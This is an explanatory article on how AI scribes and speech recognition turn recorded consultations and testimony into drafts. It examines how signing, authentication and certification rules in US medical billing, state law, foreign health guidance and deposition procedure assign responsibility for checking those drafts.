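# Human sign-off on AI-produced medical notes and legal transcripts

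## How recordings become documents, and what a signature adds

Human sign-off on an AI-produced document means that a named person reviews a machine-written note or transcript and accepts responsibility for it by signature, certificate or electronic approval. Hospitals, courts and law firms rely on it because software now turns recorded consultations, depositions (sworn testimony given outside court) and hearings into text that other people will act on. The text is a draft until a responsible person signs it. Engineers and regulators say there is a human in the loop when an AI output takes effect only after a person has approved it.

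People signed notes and transcripts long before software drafted them, but the signer's part in the writing has changed. A doctor who typed her own note, or a stenographer who took down testimony, signed a record she had made herself. With a machine draft, the signer moves from "author to editor," a phrase O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) use of clinicians in *For the record*. An editor needs to know what kinds of mistakes to expect, and these depend on how the draft was produced.

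### From sound to text

A recording passes through several stages, each using only the output of the one before. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes these stages for medical recordings. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop turns sound in the room into an electrical signal. The device measures that signal thousands of times a second and represents the measurements as numbers. Anything that made no sound is already lost at this point, such as a nod, a wince, or a swelling that the doctor examined without describing it aloud.

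Speech recognition software (ASR) then converts the numbers into words. Modern systems do this with one model that maps the signal directly onto a sequence of words (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*). The model chooses the most likely sequence based on what the sounds resemble and which words usually follow one another. Using common word patterns makes the text readable, but it also means that unclear speech can come out as clear prose. Harrington and colleagues ran a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open-source recognizer, on recordings of thirteen young British men. In 69 places, the researchers could not make out what the speaker had said. The software supplied words for 57 of those places and skipped the other twelve without marking a gap.

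Transcription software can also produce text when no one is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarizes tests by Barański and colleagues on audio without speech. One version of Whisper returned text for 40.3% of the clips, often repeated acknowledgments or phrases that resemble subtitles.

The system also has to identify who said what, which is called diarization. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from one voice and assigns each voice a role, such as doctor or patient, witness or counsel. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reports error rates of 10–20% in spontaneous, overlapping talk. A checker can resolve a doubtful attribution only by listening to that part of the audio. A record can be wrong even when every word is transcribed correctly. Kuhn gives the example of a clinician's question recorded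 as the patient's own statement. In a deposition, the same error would record a lawyer's suggestion as the witness's testimony.

The legal and medical processes differ from this point. For a deposition or a hearing, the labelled text is itself the product. In North Dakota, for example, Government Technology reported that state court administrator Sally Holewa proposed making audio recordings of every proceeding from January 2026, which speech recognition could then turn into transcripts.

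In a clinic, the transcript is usually a step toward the clinical note. An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts this note. It gives the transcript to a large language model with instructions about the note's format, and the model writes the note by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. In *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, a study of pediatric care, clinicians recorded visits on their own phones. The vendor, Abridge, used cloud servers to turn the audio into a transcript and then a progress note, which the clinician opened in a web portal to review and edit. Noteless, the product in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, also processes recordings in the cloud and produces a draft in much the same way.

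Some research systems drop the transcript. In *The Beyond Transcription Challenge*, Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues (2026) ran a competition for software that writes notes straight from audio, and they barred any text version of the conversation from passing between components. Researchers have commonly found that pipelines with a transcript do better, but transcription discards coughs, hesitations and labored breathing, and its errors carry over into the note. Without a transcript, a signer can check the note only against memory and the recording.

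### Word error rate

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. An evaluator lines up the machine's transcript with a careful human one and counts substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). Then:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

In an invented consultation of 1,000 words, a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers, "No chest pain, just the cough." The software drops the "no" and gets the other 999 words right. The word error rate is 0.1%, far below the roughly 5–12% that Harrington and colleagues give for leading systems on spontaneous speech, but the transcript now describes a patient with chest pain. If the software had kept the "no" and dropped fifty "ums" instead, the rate would be 5%, fifty times as high, but no doctor would treat the patient any differently.

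Word error rate gives every word the same weight, and this matters on real recordings as well as invented ones. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to compare 298 things patients had said with what the software had written, and to judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their judgments poorly, as did more elaborate automatic measures that try to score similarity of meaning. The clinicians gave the same rating in 79% of cases, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error was harmless or slightly harmful.

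Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, studied how transcription errors affect the finished document. They mixed background noise into 272 acted consultations, transcribed each with Whisper, and gave the transcripts to a language model whose settings they held constant. Mild, steady noise, like that in an office or cafeteria, raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54% to 17.25%. The share of unsafe outputs, those with at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at risk, roughly doubled from 13.6%. In one example, a patient says he does not see a circular rash, and the transcript omits the negation. In another, two hours of intense pain become two days. A second language model graded the outputs against facts that physicians had audited, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap between the two increases is too wide for grading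 errors alone to explain.

### Why a note is harder to check than a transcript

A transcript nearly always has a correct version, which is the words on the recording. Anyone with the audio and enough time can check a draft line by line, but errors can be hard to spot. Harrington and colleagues found that about a quarter of the substitutions in their transcripts made sense on the page and resembled the sounds spoken but changed the meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that." Reading a draft while listening can also influence what the listener hears. Still, two people who disagree about a line can replay the recording.

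What counts as an error depends on the purpose of the transcript. Dropping false starts and repetitions helps a reader who wants a clean account of a meeting. In a strictly verbatim record of testimony, the same deletions are errors, because a witness's hesitation may matter.

Unlike a transcript, a medical note has no single correct version to check it against. O'Kane and colleagues contrast transcription, which calls for fidelity to what people said, with note-writing, which calls for judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be omitted. Most of a consultation has to be omitted. They report that when different AI scribes processed the same encounter, only 35.8% of statements were consistent across the products. Some of that disagreement must be error and some is ordinary variation of the sort found between two competent doctors, but counting words cannot separate the two.

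Researchers sort the more serious faults into omissions and fabrications. An omission is something important that was said but is missing from the document. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is something in the document that nobody said or did. Both occur in transcripts. The transcript of one of Harrington and colleagues' recordings left out eleven seconds of speech, around fifty words. O'Kane and colleagues cite an orthodontic dictation in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes.

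The same faults are larger in notes. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) gives examples of fabrication, such as whole physical examinations that never took place, and of omission, such as symptoms and concerns that a patient raised. It lists misinterpretation separately, for cases where the software recognized the words correctly but got their meaning wrong. Omissions are the hardest for a reviewer to notice, because the reviewer has to remember what was said instead of questioning a sentence on the page.

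Language models also rewrite transcription errors into fluent sentences, hiding mistakes that a reader might otherwise have spotted. In the invented consultation, the faulty transcript reads "chest pain, just the cough," which is odd enough to make an attentive reader stop. The note drawn from it would read "Patient reports chest pain and cough," which looks normal. A doctor who remembers the conversation may catch the error. Otherwise she would need the audio, because the transcript contains the same error. The audio may be gone, since retention varies by product and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as the preferred practice where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but removes the best evidence of what the patient said.

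### What a signature does

A signature on a note or transcript identifies the author or the person standing in for the author, shows that the signer vouches for the content, and establishes who is responsible for errors. When the signer wrote the document herself, these functions are hard to tell apart, and lawyers have rarely needed to.

Legal texts describe the functions of a signature in slightly different ways. A 2009 United Nations guide, *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce*, lists identification, proof that the person was involved in the act of signing, and a link between that person and the content. It adds that a signature can show someone's intent to associate themselves with a document that somebody else wrote, which comes close to describing a doctor who signs a machine draft. *The Signature in Law* puts approval and adoption of the contents first. It also describes a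 cautionary function, in which having to sign warns people to take care before they commit themselves. It adds that electronic signing suggests a weaker sense of personal involvement than a handwritten name.

Some rules require signers to state what function their signature serves. Under the US Food and Drug Administration regulation *Signature manifestations* (eCFR), a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship." The regulation treats reviewing a record and taking responsibility for it as separate, and in practice a person can do one without the other.

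Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain example has twenty drafts waiting at the end of the day. She opens the note, clicks "Sign" two seconds later and moves on. The system attaches her name and the time, so the record identifies her. She also now answers for the note, since, as Kuhn writes, clinicians remain responsible for the content of what they sign. But she signed too quickly to check the note, so she has not really vouched for it. The next doctor to open the chart will still take her signature as confirmation of the chest pain.

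For business and consumer transactions, the U.S. Code defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record." The definition doesn't require the person to have read the record. The United Nations model law on electronic commerce requires a method that identifies the person and indicates approval of the information, and a click can indicate approval even if the person has no grounds for it. Medicine and the courts have stricter rules. Authenticating an entry in a medical record means that its identified author confirms it is theirs and is complete and accurate, while certifying a court transcript means signing a statement that it is a true record of what people said.

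### What a signer risks

Signers face pressure from four sources: negligence claims, professional discipline, payment rules and court sanctions.

Negligence is the usual ground for suing someone whose carelessness caused harm. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages, according to LibreTexts' *Negligence* and FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* Topaz and colleagues describe an older speech recognition error in which the software wrote "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow," and the patient underwent an unnecessary procedure. To win against the doctor who signed, a patient in that position would have to show that the doctor owed her reasonable care (duty) and that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the mistake before signing (breach). She would also have to show that the error led to the procedure in a way the law recognizes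 (causation), and that the procedure injured her or cost her money (damages). If nobody acts on a wrong note, a claim over it fails at causation, however carelessly the doctor signed it. Topaz and colleagues call liability for AI scribe errors unresolved.

Discipline, payment rules and court sanctions can all apply even when nobody has been physically harmed. The boards that license doctors, lawyers and, in many states, court reporters can issue a reprimand or suspend or revoke a license. Medicare, the US federal insurance program for older and disabled people, and private insurers pay for care based on the record. They can refuse payment or demand it back if the signature is missing or the note describes work that did not happen. An auditor can easily spot a missing signature but can't tell from a signed note whether anyone read it. Judges can fine a lawyer who signs a filing without checking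 it, or strike the filing from the case.

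## Signature rules for medical records

Federal and state rules both apply to the clinical notes that American doctors sign. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare patients and has separate rules for which records will support a payment. The state that licenses the doctor has its own standard for what a record must contain. Officials wrote most of these rules for notes that doctors typed, dictated or spoke aloud to a human assistant, and now apply them to notes drafted by software.

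### The hospital rule

The central federal rule is paragraph (c)(1) of *42 CFR 482.24* (eCFR), one of the conditions a hospital must meet to take part in Medicare. Every entry in a patient's record must be legible and complete. The "person responsible for providing or evaluating the service" must date, time and authenticate it, on paper or electronically, in line with the hospital's policies. The rule applies to hospitals and not to independent doctors' offices, but payers and state boards may hold doctors in those offices to similar standards.

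CMS's *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2009), which inspectors use during hospital visits, requires hospitals to have a way to identify the author of each entry. They must also have a way to make each author take a specific action to verify that the entry is accurate and that it is either her own or one she is responsible for. A doctor may therefore authenticate text that she is responsible for but did not write, which could include notes drafted by software.

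Under CMS's definition, a complete medical record must identify the patient, support the diagnosis, justify the care, document the course and results of treatment, and help the next clinician continue that care. An AI draft can fail this standard even if every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out the symptom that led the doctor to order a scan. A doctor who signs the note is therefore vouching that it is complete as well as accurate.

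The regulation sets no deadline in hours for signing a progress note. It gives hospitals 30 days after a patient's discharge to complete the record, and a hospital can set shorter limits. The practitioner must date and time her signature separately, because a date already on the document may not show when she authenticated it. It is enough for the system to automatically print the time she reviewed the transcription. Once she has authenticated the entry, the hospital must be able to show how it prevents changes to it. Any redrafting by the software has to happen before the doctor signs, and later corrections should go in a visible amendment.

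No one else may sign a doctor's notes for her. CMS forbids doctors to give their signature stamps or authentication codes to anyone else, and a colleague who signs with her password breaks this rule. Software may not apply her signature by itself either, because the author has to take the verifying action.

Inspectors check compliance by sampling open and closed records. They look for missing dates, times and signatures, ask the hospital to demonstrate its security features, and check whether staff authenticate documents only after they have been created. A hospital that falls short has to correct the problem and, in the extreme case, can be removed from Medicare. The inspection procedure does not include comparing signed notes with what happened during the patient encounter.

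### Auto-authentication

When doctors dictated their notes, a typist later transcribed the recording and returned the text for signature. A hospital could skip this last step by letting the doctor approve a report in advance, or by treating it as approved unless the doctor objected before a deadline. CMS does not accept either of these forms of auto-authentication.

Its guidelines reject any system in which a practitioner authenticates an entry "that he or she cannot review," such as one that nobody has transcribed yet or an electronic entry that the system cannot display. The hospital must have a way to determine that the practitioner authenticated the entry after it was created. Failing to disapprove an entry within a set period does not count as authenticating it.

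This is the closest existing federal rule to one on unread AI drafts, because the harm is the same in both cases. The record carries the name of a doctor who never compared the text with what happened. The case for a ban is arguably stronger with AI scribes, because a typist worked from words the doctor had chosen for the record, while an AI scribe processes a whole conversation and selects what goes into the note.

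Whether the ban applies depends on how the software handles the signature. CMS explicitly prohibits treating silence as approval, so a hospital's AI scribe could not file a draft and mark it as signed because the doctor had not changed it within 48 hours. A setting that attached the doctor's signature as soon as the software finished drafting would also fail, because she would have approved the text before it was written.

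The doctor in the chest-pain example, who clicked "Sign" two seconds after opening the note, is harder to catch. The note existed, the screen displayed it, and she took a specific action. CMS aimed its ban at entries that a practitioner *cannot* review, and she could have reviewed this one. She did not verify the note's accuracy, as a separate requirement calls for, but that requirement falls on the hospital, which must have a method for obtaining the verification. A button labeled "I have reviewed this note and it is accurate" is arguably such a method, even if the person pressing it has read nothing.

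The rules are less clear on signing a batch of drafts with one click. The doctor could have reviewed every draft first, but CMS wants an action that verifies "the entry being authenticated," and one click on a list of twenty notes is weak evidence that the doctor verified each one. A hospital that allowed this would struggle to explain to an inspector how its method differs from approving notes in bulk.

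### Medicare payment

CMS reviews payments under separate instructions, most recently revised in *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (CMS, 2024). They state that conditions of participation are not conditions of payment, so a hospital does not lose payment for every note just because its signature process has a defect.

Medicare can still pay a claim when a note is unsigned. The contractors who review claims for CMS need a signature when a statute, regulation or coverage policy specifically requires one, or when they doubt that a document is genuine. If no specific requirement applies and the rest of the record makes clear who wrote the note, they disregard the missing signature and review the claim. If a requirement does apply, or the document looks doubtful, they can ask for proof of authorship, deny the claim or refer the case to fraud investigators.

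The usual proof is an attestation, a signed and dated statement in which the author confirms the entry. The contractor asks the biller whether it wants to submit one and allows 20 calendar days. Only the author may sign it, not a partner in the same practice. An attestation also can't be used to backdate a signature required before a certain event, such as a doctor's approval of a treatment plan before therapy begins.

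In CMS's sample wording, the practitioner attests that the entry "accurately reflects signatures/notations that I made" when treating the patient. This suits a handwritten chart but fits an AI draft poorly, because the doctor may have made no notations. CMS does not require this wording, so she can describe more accurately what she did. The larger problem is that a doctor who attests months later to a note she never checked must rely on her memory of one visit among hundreds.

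CMS has been less clear about how late a signature may come. Its fact sheet *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (CMS, 2024) tells practitioners not to add late signatures beyond the short delay that transcription involves, and to send an attestation instead. Similarly, *Signature Requirement Questions and Answers*, from the Medicare contractor Noridian, says that doctors should in most cases sign when they provide the service and that longer delays may need explaining. A commentator in ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature* objected that no regulation sets such a limit and that a person can sign a document late. The objection seems right about the general rule, since the 2024 instructions contain no deadline in hours or days. A practice would still be unwise to rely on it, because the contractor makes the initial decision on whether to pay.

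Doctors who dictated their notes had to wait for a typist before signing. An AI scribe can produce a draft soon after the patient leaves, so the doctor has less reason to sign late and can check the note while she still remembers the visit. A practice that lets drafts pile up until the weekend loses most of that advantage.

### Human scribes and AI scribes

Medicare already had rules for notes written by someone other than the doctor. Many practices employ human scribes, who sit in on the visit and write the note. Under Medicare's 2024 payment instructions, the scribe does not have to sign or date anything. By signing, the treating practitioner "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided."

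That statement is about the result, and the practitioner makes no promise about how she reached her view, such as by reading the whole note. The same instructions do mention review in one unusual case, when a practitioner whose disability prevents her from signing by hand uses a rubber stamp. Medicare accepts the stamp, and by using it she certifies that she has reviewed the document. CMS also comes closer to requiring a reading when a doctor relies on a medical student's account of a visit. In its 2024 fact sheet, CMS tells the doctor to "review and verify" that account, but it did not use those words for scribes.

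The Medicare contractors' descriptions of a scribe's job make the reason clearer. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) collects their policies in its *Scribe FAQ*, last updated in 2021. One contractor called the scribe a "living recorder" who documents the physician's words and actions as they happen, and considered any other way of working inappropriate. Another allowed scribes to record only what the provider had specifically dictated. ACEP itself allows one exception, letting scribes gather the patient's background history and list of symptoms. Since scribes made no clinical judgments, they needed no particular training.

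A doctor whose scribe writes down only what she says already knows most of what the note contains, so a light check may be enough. An AI scribe isn't limited to the doctor's words, so she cannot assume she knows what the draft contains. *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, a UTHealth Houston compliance page, gives the example of a patient who remarks, "We've been exhausted with the kids lately," and a draft that reports fatigue and increased stress at home. A human scribe limited to the doctor's dictation would have left the remark out.

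CMS treats the software much as it treats a typist. Its *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* announced that a revised fact sheet covered artificial intelligence. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, reports in *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025) that a physician or other qualified practitioner must sign to authenticate records transcribed by another party, including AI and dictation software. This requirement does not specify how carefully the signer has to read, and "transcribed" is a poor description of a note that a language model composed.

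UTHealth Houston says the AI scribe is "invisible to the payers." Payers want a note that reflects what happened at the visit and care little about what produced it. The university still tells its practitioners to review the entire note, remove anything fabricated, and attest that they have "reviewed and verified" it. It lists records showing rapid sign-off as an audit risk, so the system's logs could later be used against a doctor who signs in two seconds.

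The expectation of review also appears in federal documents that do not require it. ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a background paper from the US health department, describes provider review as necessary because providers are responsible for the accuracy of the record. In July 2026 CMS proposed that its program of performance-based payment adjustments reward the use of AI to improve patient care. One qualifying example was "AI-generated notes with clinician review," according to HCC Buddy (2026), a site for medical coders. The proposal would let practices earn credit for reviewed notes without penalizing unreviewed ones.

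### Texas and other state laws

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, imposes a limited duty to review AI-created records. A practitioner may use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if she acts within the scope of her license, no other law prohibits the use, and she reviews "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards. She must also tell her patients that she uses the technology.

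The act does not mention scribes. Its definition of diagnostic purposes includes recommending a diagnosis or a course of treatment based on the patient's medical record, and a program that only drafts notes does neither. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* says the duties fall on those who use AI for diagnosis, and the American Medical Association reads the act the same way. On that reading, a doctor who uses AI only to draft notes has no duty of review under the act.

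It is less clear how the act applies in two situations. Some scribes now suggest diagnoses or tests alongside the note, and a doctor who turns on that feature is probably using AI for diagnostic purposes. Another doctor might use a plain scribe and a separate diagnostic program. Because the condition covers *all* records created with AI, her use of the diagnostic program may bring her scribe's notes within the act as well. The wording supports this reading, although it would be odd if her duty to check a note depended on what other software she had installed.

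The standard of review is vague too. According to a House analysis for the Texas Legislature, an earlier draft would have required practitioners to review AI-created information to ensure that it was accurate. A House amendment replaced this with the reference to Texas Medical Board standards. The March 2025 version of the Board's general rule, *Medical Records*, required a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each encounter. It also required any pre-populated fields in the examination findings to contain current and accurate information, which helps guard against a draft that reports an examination nobody performed. But the rule has no instructions on how to review a record, so a doctor trying to comply has to read closely enough to be sure that the finished note meets the content requirements.

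The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. After three violations, a licensing agency can discipline the practitioner, including by suspending or revoking her license. These penalties apply to the whole chapter on electronic health records, which also regulates matters such as where providers store data.

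A second Texas law, House Bill 149, requires providers who use AI systems in treatment to tell patients by the date of treatment, according to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT. In TMLT's sample notice for ambient scribes, the practice tells patients that the attending provider will review the transcription before notes enter the chart. A practice that adopts this notice has promised its patients that review, even if S.B. 1188 does not require it.

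Illinois law covers AI scribes more directly, though only for psychotherapy. A 2025 law lets licensed therapists use AI to prepare client records, including therapy notes, as long as they keep full responsibility for the output. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first consent in writing. Like the Medicare rules, the law does not specify how therapists should check the draft.

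### Medical boards

A state medical board can discipline a doctor for poor records whether or not a statute mentions AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises these boards but cannot bind them. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) lists clinical documentation among the uses of AI it covers, along with diagnosis and treatment selection, so its policy includes AI scribes, which the Texas act may not cover.

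TMLT's *Using AI medical scribes* summarizes the federation's position that physicians remain fully responsible for the content of all medical documentation, however they produced it. The insurer also discourages automatic signatures on AI-generated content and advises doctors to set aside time each day to review drafts before signing. This advice fills some of the gap in the auto-authentication rule, because a doctor who follows it will have read the note, not just had the chance to. But it is risk management advice from an insurer, and a board would have to adopt something similar before treating it as a standard.

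More specific guidance may follow from a workgroup on regulating AI in medical practice, which FSMB (2026) announced in May 2026. The workgroup will write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. For now, a doctor who is "fully responsible" for a note knows that the board will blame her if it is bad, but not how much checking would have been enough.

### England, Australia and Canada

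Health authorities elsewhere also make the clinician responsible for the note, but they differ in how much they ask of the organization that buys the software. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, expects clinicians to check the output. Before anyone uses the product, the hospital or practice must also have a clinical safety officer, formally assess how the product could harm patients, and complete a data protection assessment. It must then monitor the product in use. Under this approach, the clinician's review is one safeguard among several, and managers also fail in their duty if they deploy a scribe with no plan for its errors.

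Australian guidance focuses on the individual practitioner. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), which registers health professionals, advises that practitioners who use an AI scribe are responsible for checking that the record is accurate and relevant. They should also obtain the patient's consent to the recording and understand the tool well enough to use it safely. Relevance is a helpful addition to the American criteria of completeness and accuracy, because a note that includes a patient's remark about her tiring children may be accurate but still bad.

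In Canada, much of the practical advice comes from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal proceedings. In answers to common questions about AI scribes, published in December 2023, the association likewise says that physicians remain responsible for an accurate and complete record and tells them to review what the software produces. Like Ahpra, it treats this as a professional obligation and does not prescribe a signature procedure as detailed as the one CMS imposes on hospitals.

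A doctor in any of these countries would be at fault for approving the false report of chest pain. The English guidance puts more emphasis on why she had twenty drafts waiting and whether anyone had measured how often the software omits a negation. American hospitals can examine both issues, but the federal signature rule is about authentication and does not require them to.

### When a scribe is a medical device

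Medical device regulators can require evidence about a product before clinicians use it. If they treated AI scribes as devices, some of the burden of catching errors would move from the signer to the manufacturer. The classification depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do, and the three main English-speaking regulators differ on which uses make it a device.

In 2016, the US Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for electronic patient records that serve as the equivalent of a paper chart. Among other conditions, the records must be "created, stored, transferred, or reviewed by health care professionals" or people they supervise, and the software must not be intended to interpret or analyze them for diagnosis or treatment. Vendors generally sell AI scribes without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration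 (FDA), on the grounds that a scribe only documents care.

Clinician review supports that position but is not strictly a legal requirement. The exclusion covers records that professionals created, stored, transferred, or reviewed, so a record they stored could qualify even if none of them had reviewed it. The ban on interpretation is stricter. A program that lists possible diagnoses the doctor never mentioned does more than keep a chart, and its maker would need a different exclusion, the one for clinical decision support. That exclusion requires the software to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

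The distinction between having an opportunity to review and actually reviewing, which limits the auto-authentication ban, also applies to device regulation. Decision-support software can stay outside that regulation if it gives clinicians a real opportunity to check its reasoning, regardless of how often they do so. If most users accepted every suggestion unread, the software's legal status could remain the same even though the safeguard that justified it had largely disappeared.

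NHS England takes a stricter view of ordinary scribes. According to its 2025 guidance, software that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarize a consultation probably is. NHS England tells NHS organizations to choose products with at least Class I status, the lowest-risk class, from the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). For most Class I products, the manufacturer declares its own compliance and registers the device, and no outside body tests it first. The status lets the regulator hold the manufacturer to account, but it does not prove that the notes are accurate.

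Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) treats an AI scribe as a medical device if it interprets a consultation, for instance by proposing a diagnosis or treatment the practitioner did not state. The supplier generally has to enter such a scribe in the national register before selling it. A scribe that only turns the conversation into a written record is not a medical device. Summaries are harder to classify, because deciding which parts of a consultation matter already takes some interpretation.

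The same product can therefore be an unregulated record-keeping tool in Texas, a probable Class I device in Manchester and, depending on its features, either one in Sydney. An update can bring an unregulated scribe under device regulation if the vendor adds a panel of suggested diagnoses to software that used to write only notes. The clinician may see only a new box on the screen, but in Texas that feature could also bring her within S.B. 1188. In Britain and Australia, her promise to review everything would not remove the product from regulation, because its classification depends on the purpose the manufacturer gave it.

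## Certification of depositions and court transcripts

Unlike a doctor, who signs a note about a visit they took part in, the person who certifies a transcript should have no part in the case beyond recording it, because the two sides will later argue over the words. The certificate also depends on people to put the witness under oath, record the testimony, turn it into text and vouch for the transcript, which the witness may then correct. Software with a microphone and speech recognition can do much of the recording and typing. American courts and legislatures disagree about which steps still need a licensed person, and the Supreme Court of Texas gave its answer for depositions on December 4, 2026.

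### From the oath to the corrections

In a federal civil case, most of these acts fall to one person, whom the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure call the officer. Rule 28, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires the officer to have legal authority to administer oaths or an appointment from the court. A court reporter often does the job, but a notary can too, because the rule requires neither shorthand nor a reporter's license. The officer may not be a party's relative, employee or lawyer, work for a party's lawyer, or have a financial interest in the case.

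Under Rule 30, the officer opens the deposition by stating her name and business address, the date, time and place, and the names of the witness and everyone else present. She also administers the oath to the witness. The party who called the deposition chooses whether to record it by audio, video or stenography (shorthand typed on a special keyboard). Other parties may add a second method at their own expense. The officer must record the testimony herself or have someone do it in her presence and under her direction.

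After the deposition, the court reporter certifies in writing that she swore in the witness and that the deposition "accurately records the witness's testimony." She sends the sealed record to the lawyer who arranged for it and keeps her shorthand notes or a copy of the recording. Anyone who doubts a line of the transcript can check it against those notes or that recording, whereas a doctor has no such record to check once her AI scribe has deleted the audio.

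Rule 30(e) gives the witness 30 days to review the record, but only if she or a party requests the review before the deposition ends. If she wants changes "in form or substance," she signs a list of them with her reasons, and the officer attaches it to the certificate. *Re Writing the Record* (Macchiaroli and Tarim, 2008) found that some federal courts allowed only corrections of transcription errors, some also allowed clarifications of answers, and some allowed changes of any kind. Critics of allowing any change worry that lawyers will coach witnesses into better answers. Defenders point to the word "substance" in the rule.

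A witness's list of changes to a machine-drafted transcript could include both corrections of the software's mistakes and revisions to her own testimony. A judge who has the recording can tell them apart. The witness is a useful checker because she knows what she meant to say, but she has little reason to correct an error that helps her.

The federal rules are least specific about transcription. Once the officer has recorded a deposition on video, Rule 30 allows any party to "arrange to transcribe" it and does not specify who must do the work. Rule 32 requires a party who offers deposition testimony in court to supply a transcript. Rule 29 lets the parties agree to take a deposition before any person and in any manner. These rules do not expressly stop a lawyer from transcribing the officer's recording with speech recognition. But if the officer certified only the recording, no neutral person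 has vouched for the transcript.

### What the certificate proves

Section 753(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code, as published by FindLaw, lets federal courts record their sessions by shorthand, electronic sound recording "or any other method," subject to regulations and the judge's approval. The reporter, or another person the court designates, certifies the original notes or recording and files them with the clerk, who keeps them for at least ten years. If a party or a judge orders a transcript, the same person prepares it and certifies it too. The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022) includes a sample oath in which reporters swear to report all proceedings "faithfully, impartially, and truly."

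Congress provided that a transcript with this second certificate "shall be deemed prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony, meaning that a court accepts it as correct until someone shows otherwise. Suppose a certified transcript has a defendant saying "I did look at that," and he insists that he said "I didn't." The prosecutor can rely on the line without first calling a witness to prove that the transcript is accurate. Without a certificate, the prosecutor would first have to show that the text was a fair account of what the defendant said. With one, the defense has the burden of proving the mistake, using evidence such as the recording or the reporter's notes.

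The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Edward Carter and Odessa Slater* (1965), a drug prosecution, shows how a transcript can be challenged. The transcript had a detective describing a street corner "where Bob, Lee and I entered my automobile." A narcotics agent had not placed Bob there, and defense counsel used the contradiction in his closing argument to attack the agent's credibility. The judge checked his own notes and told the court reporter to check his notes too. The reporter found that, while dictating the transcript, he had misread his indistinct shorthand for "whereupon" as "where Bob."

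The judge offered to explain the error to the jury and gave counsel more time to argue. The defendants appealed, claiming that the statute barred the correction. The appeals court disagreed, because a transcript that is correct only "prima facie" can be corrected. It added that if counsel had insisted on the original version, they might well have been entitled to cross-examine the reporter and call an expert.

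Nobody can cross-examine speech recognition software about the transcript it produces. But the reporter in that case had to vouch for his reading of notes that only someone with his training could follow, whereas a judge and both lawyers could have listened to a recording themselves.

The presumption applies however carefully the certifier checked the text. A reporter who compares every line of a machine draft with the audio can sign the same certificate as one who skims the draft, and in both cases the burden shifts equally to the opponent, who then has to find the mistakes. An error like "where Bob" may be noticed because it contradicts another witness, but an error that fits the rest of the testimony gives nobody a reason to check the recording.

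One federal form does describe how the reporter checked the record. Courts do not have to transcribe every arraignment, plea and sentencing if they have a certified sound recording on file. In vLex's *Certificate of Official Court Reporter*, the reporter states, "I have played back the recording," and certifies that it is true, intelligible and fit to transcribe. A reporter who signs without listening has made a false statement about her own conduct, which is easier to prove than a careless judgment about accuracy. The form covers only the recording, not any later transcript of it.

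Rule 30 has no "prima facie" clause for depositions, but Rule 32 also requires the objector to act. A party loses any objection to how the officer transcribed or certified the testimony unless it moves to suppress the deposition promptly after it learns of the problem, or could have learned of it with reasonable care.

### State limits on who may make a transcript

Some states allow only people they have certified to prepare transcripts for their courts. In Michigan, *Rule 8.108. Court Reporters and Recorders* allows only certified reporters, recorders and voice writers to prepare transcripts of court proceedings and of depositions taken under the state's rules. (A voice writer repeats the testimony into a microphone inside a mask.) A lawyer may have an uncertified person videotape a deposition, but a certified person must still prepare the transcript.

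Certification gives the state some control over the signer. Signers must pass an examination to be certified and must renew the certification every year, and a board of judges, reporters, recorders and a lawyer can revoke it for good cause after a hearing. The signer's certification number appears on the title page and the certificate page of each transcript, so a reader can trace who was responsible for it. Someone who does the work without certification cannot sue to collect a fee for it.

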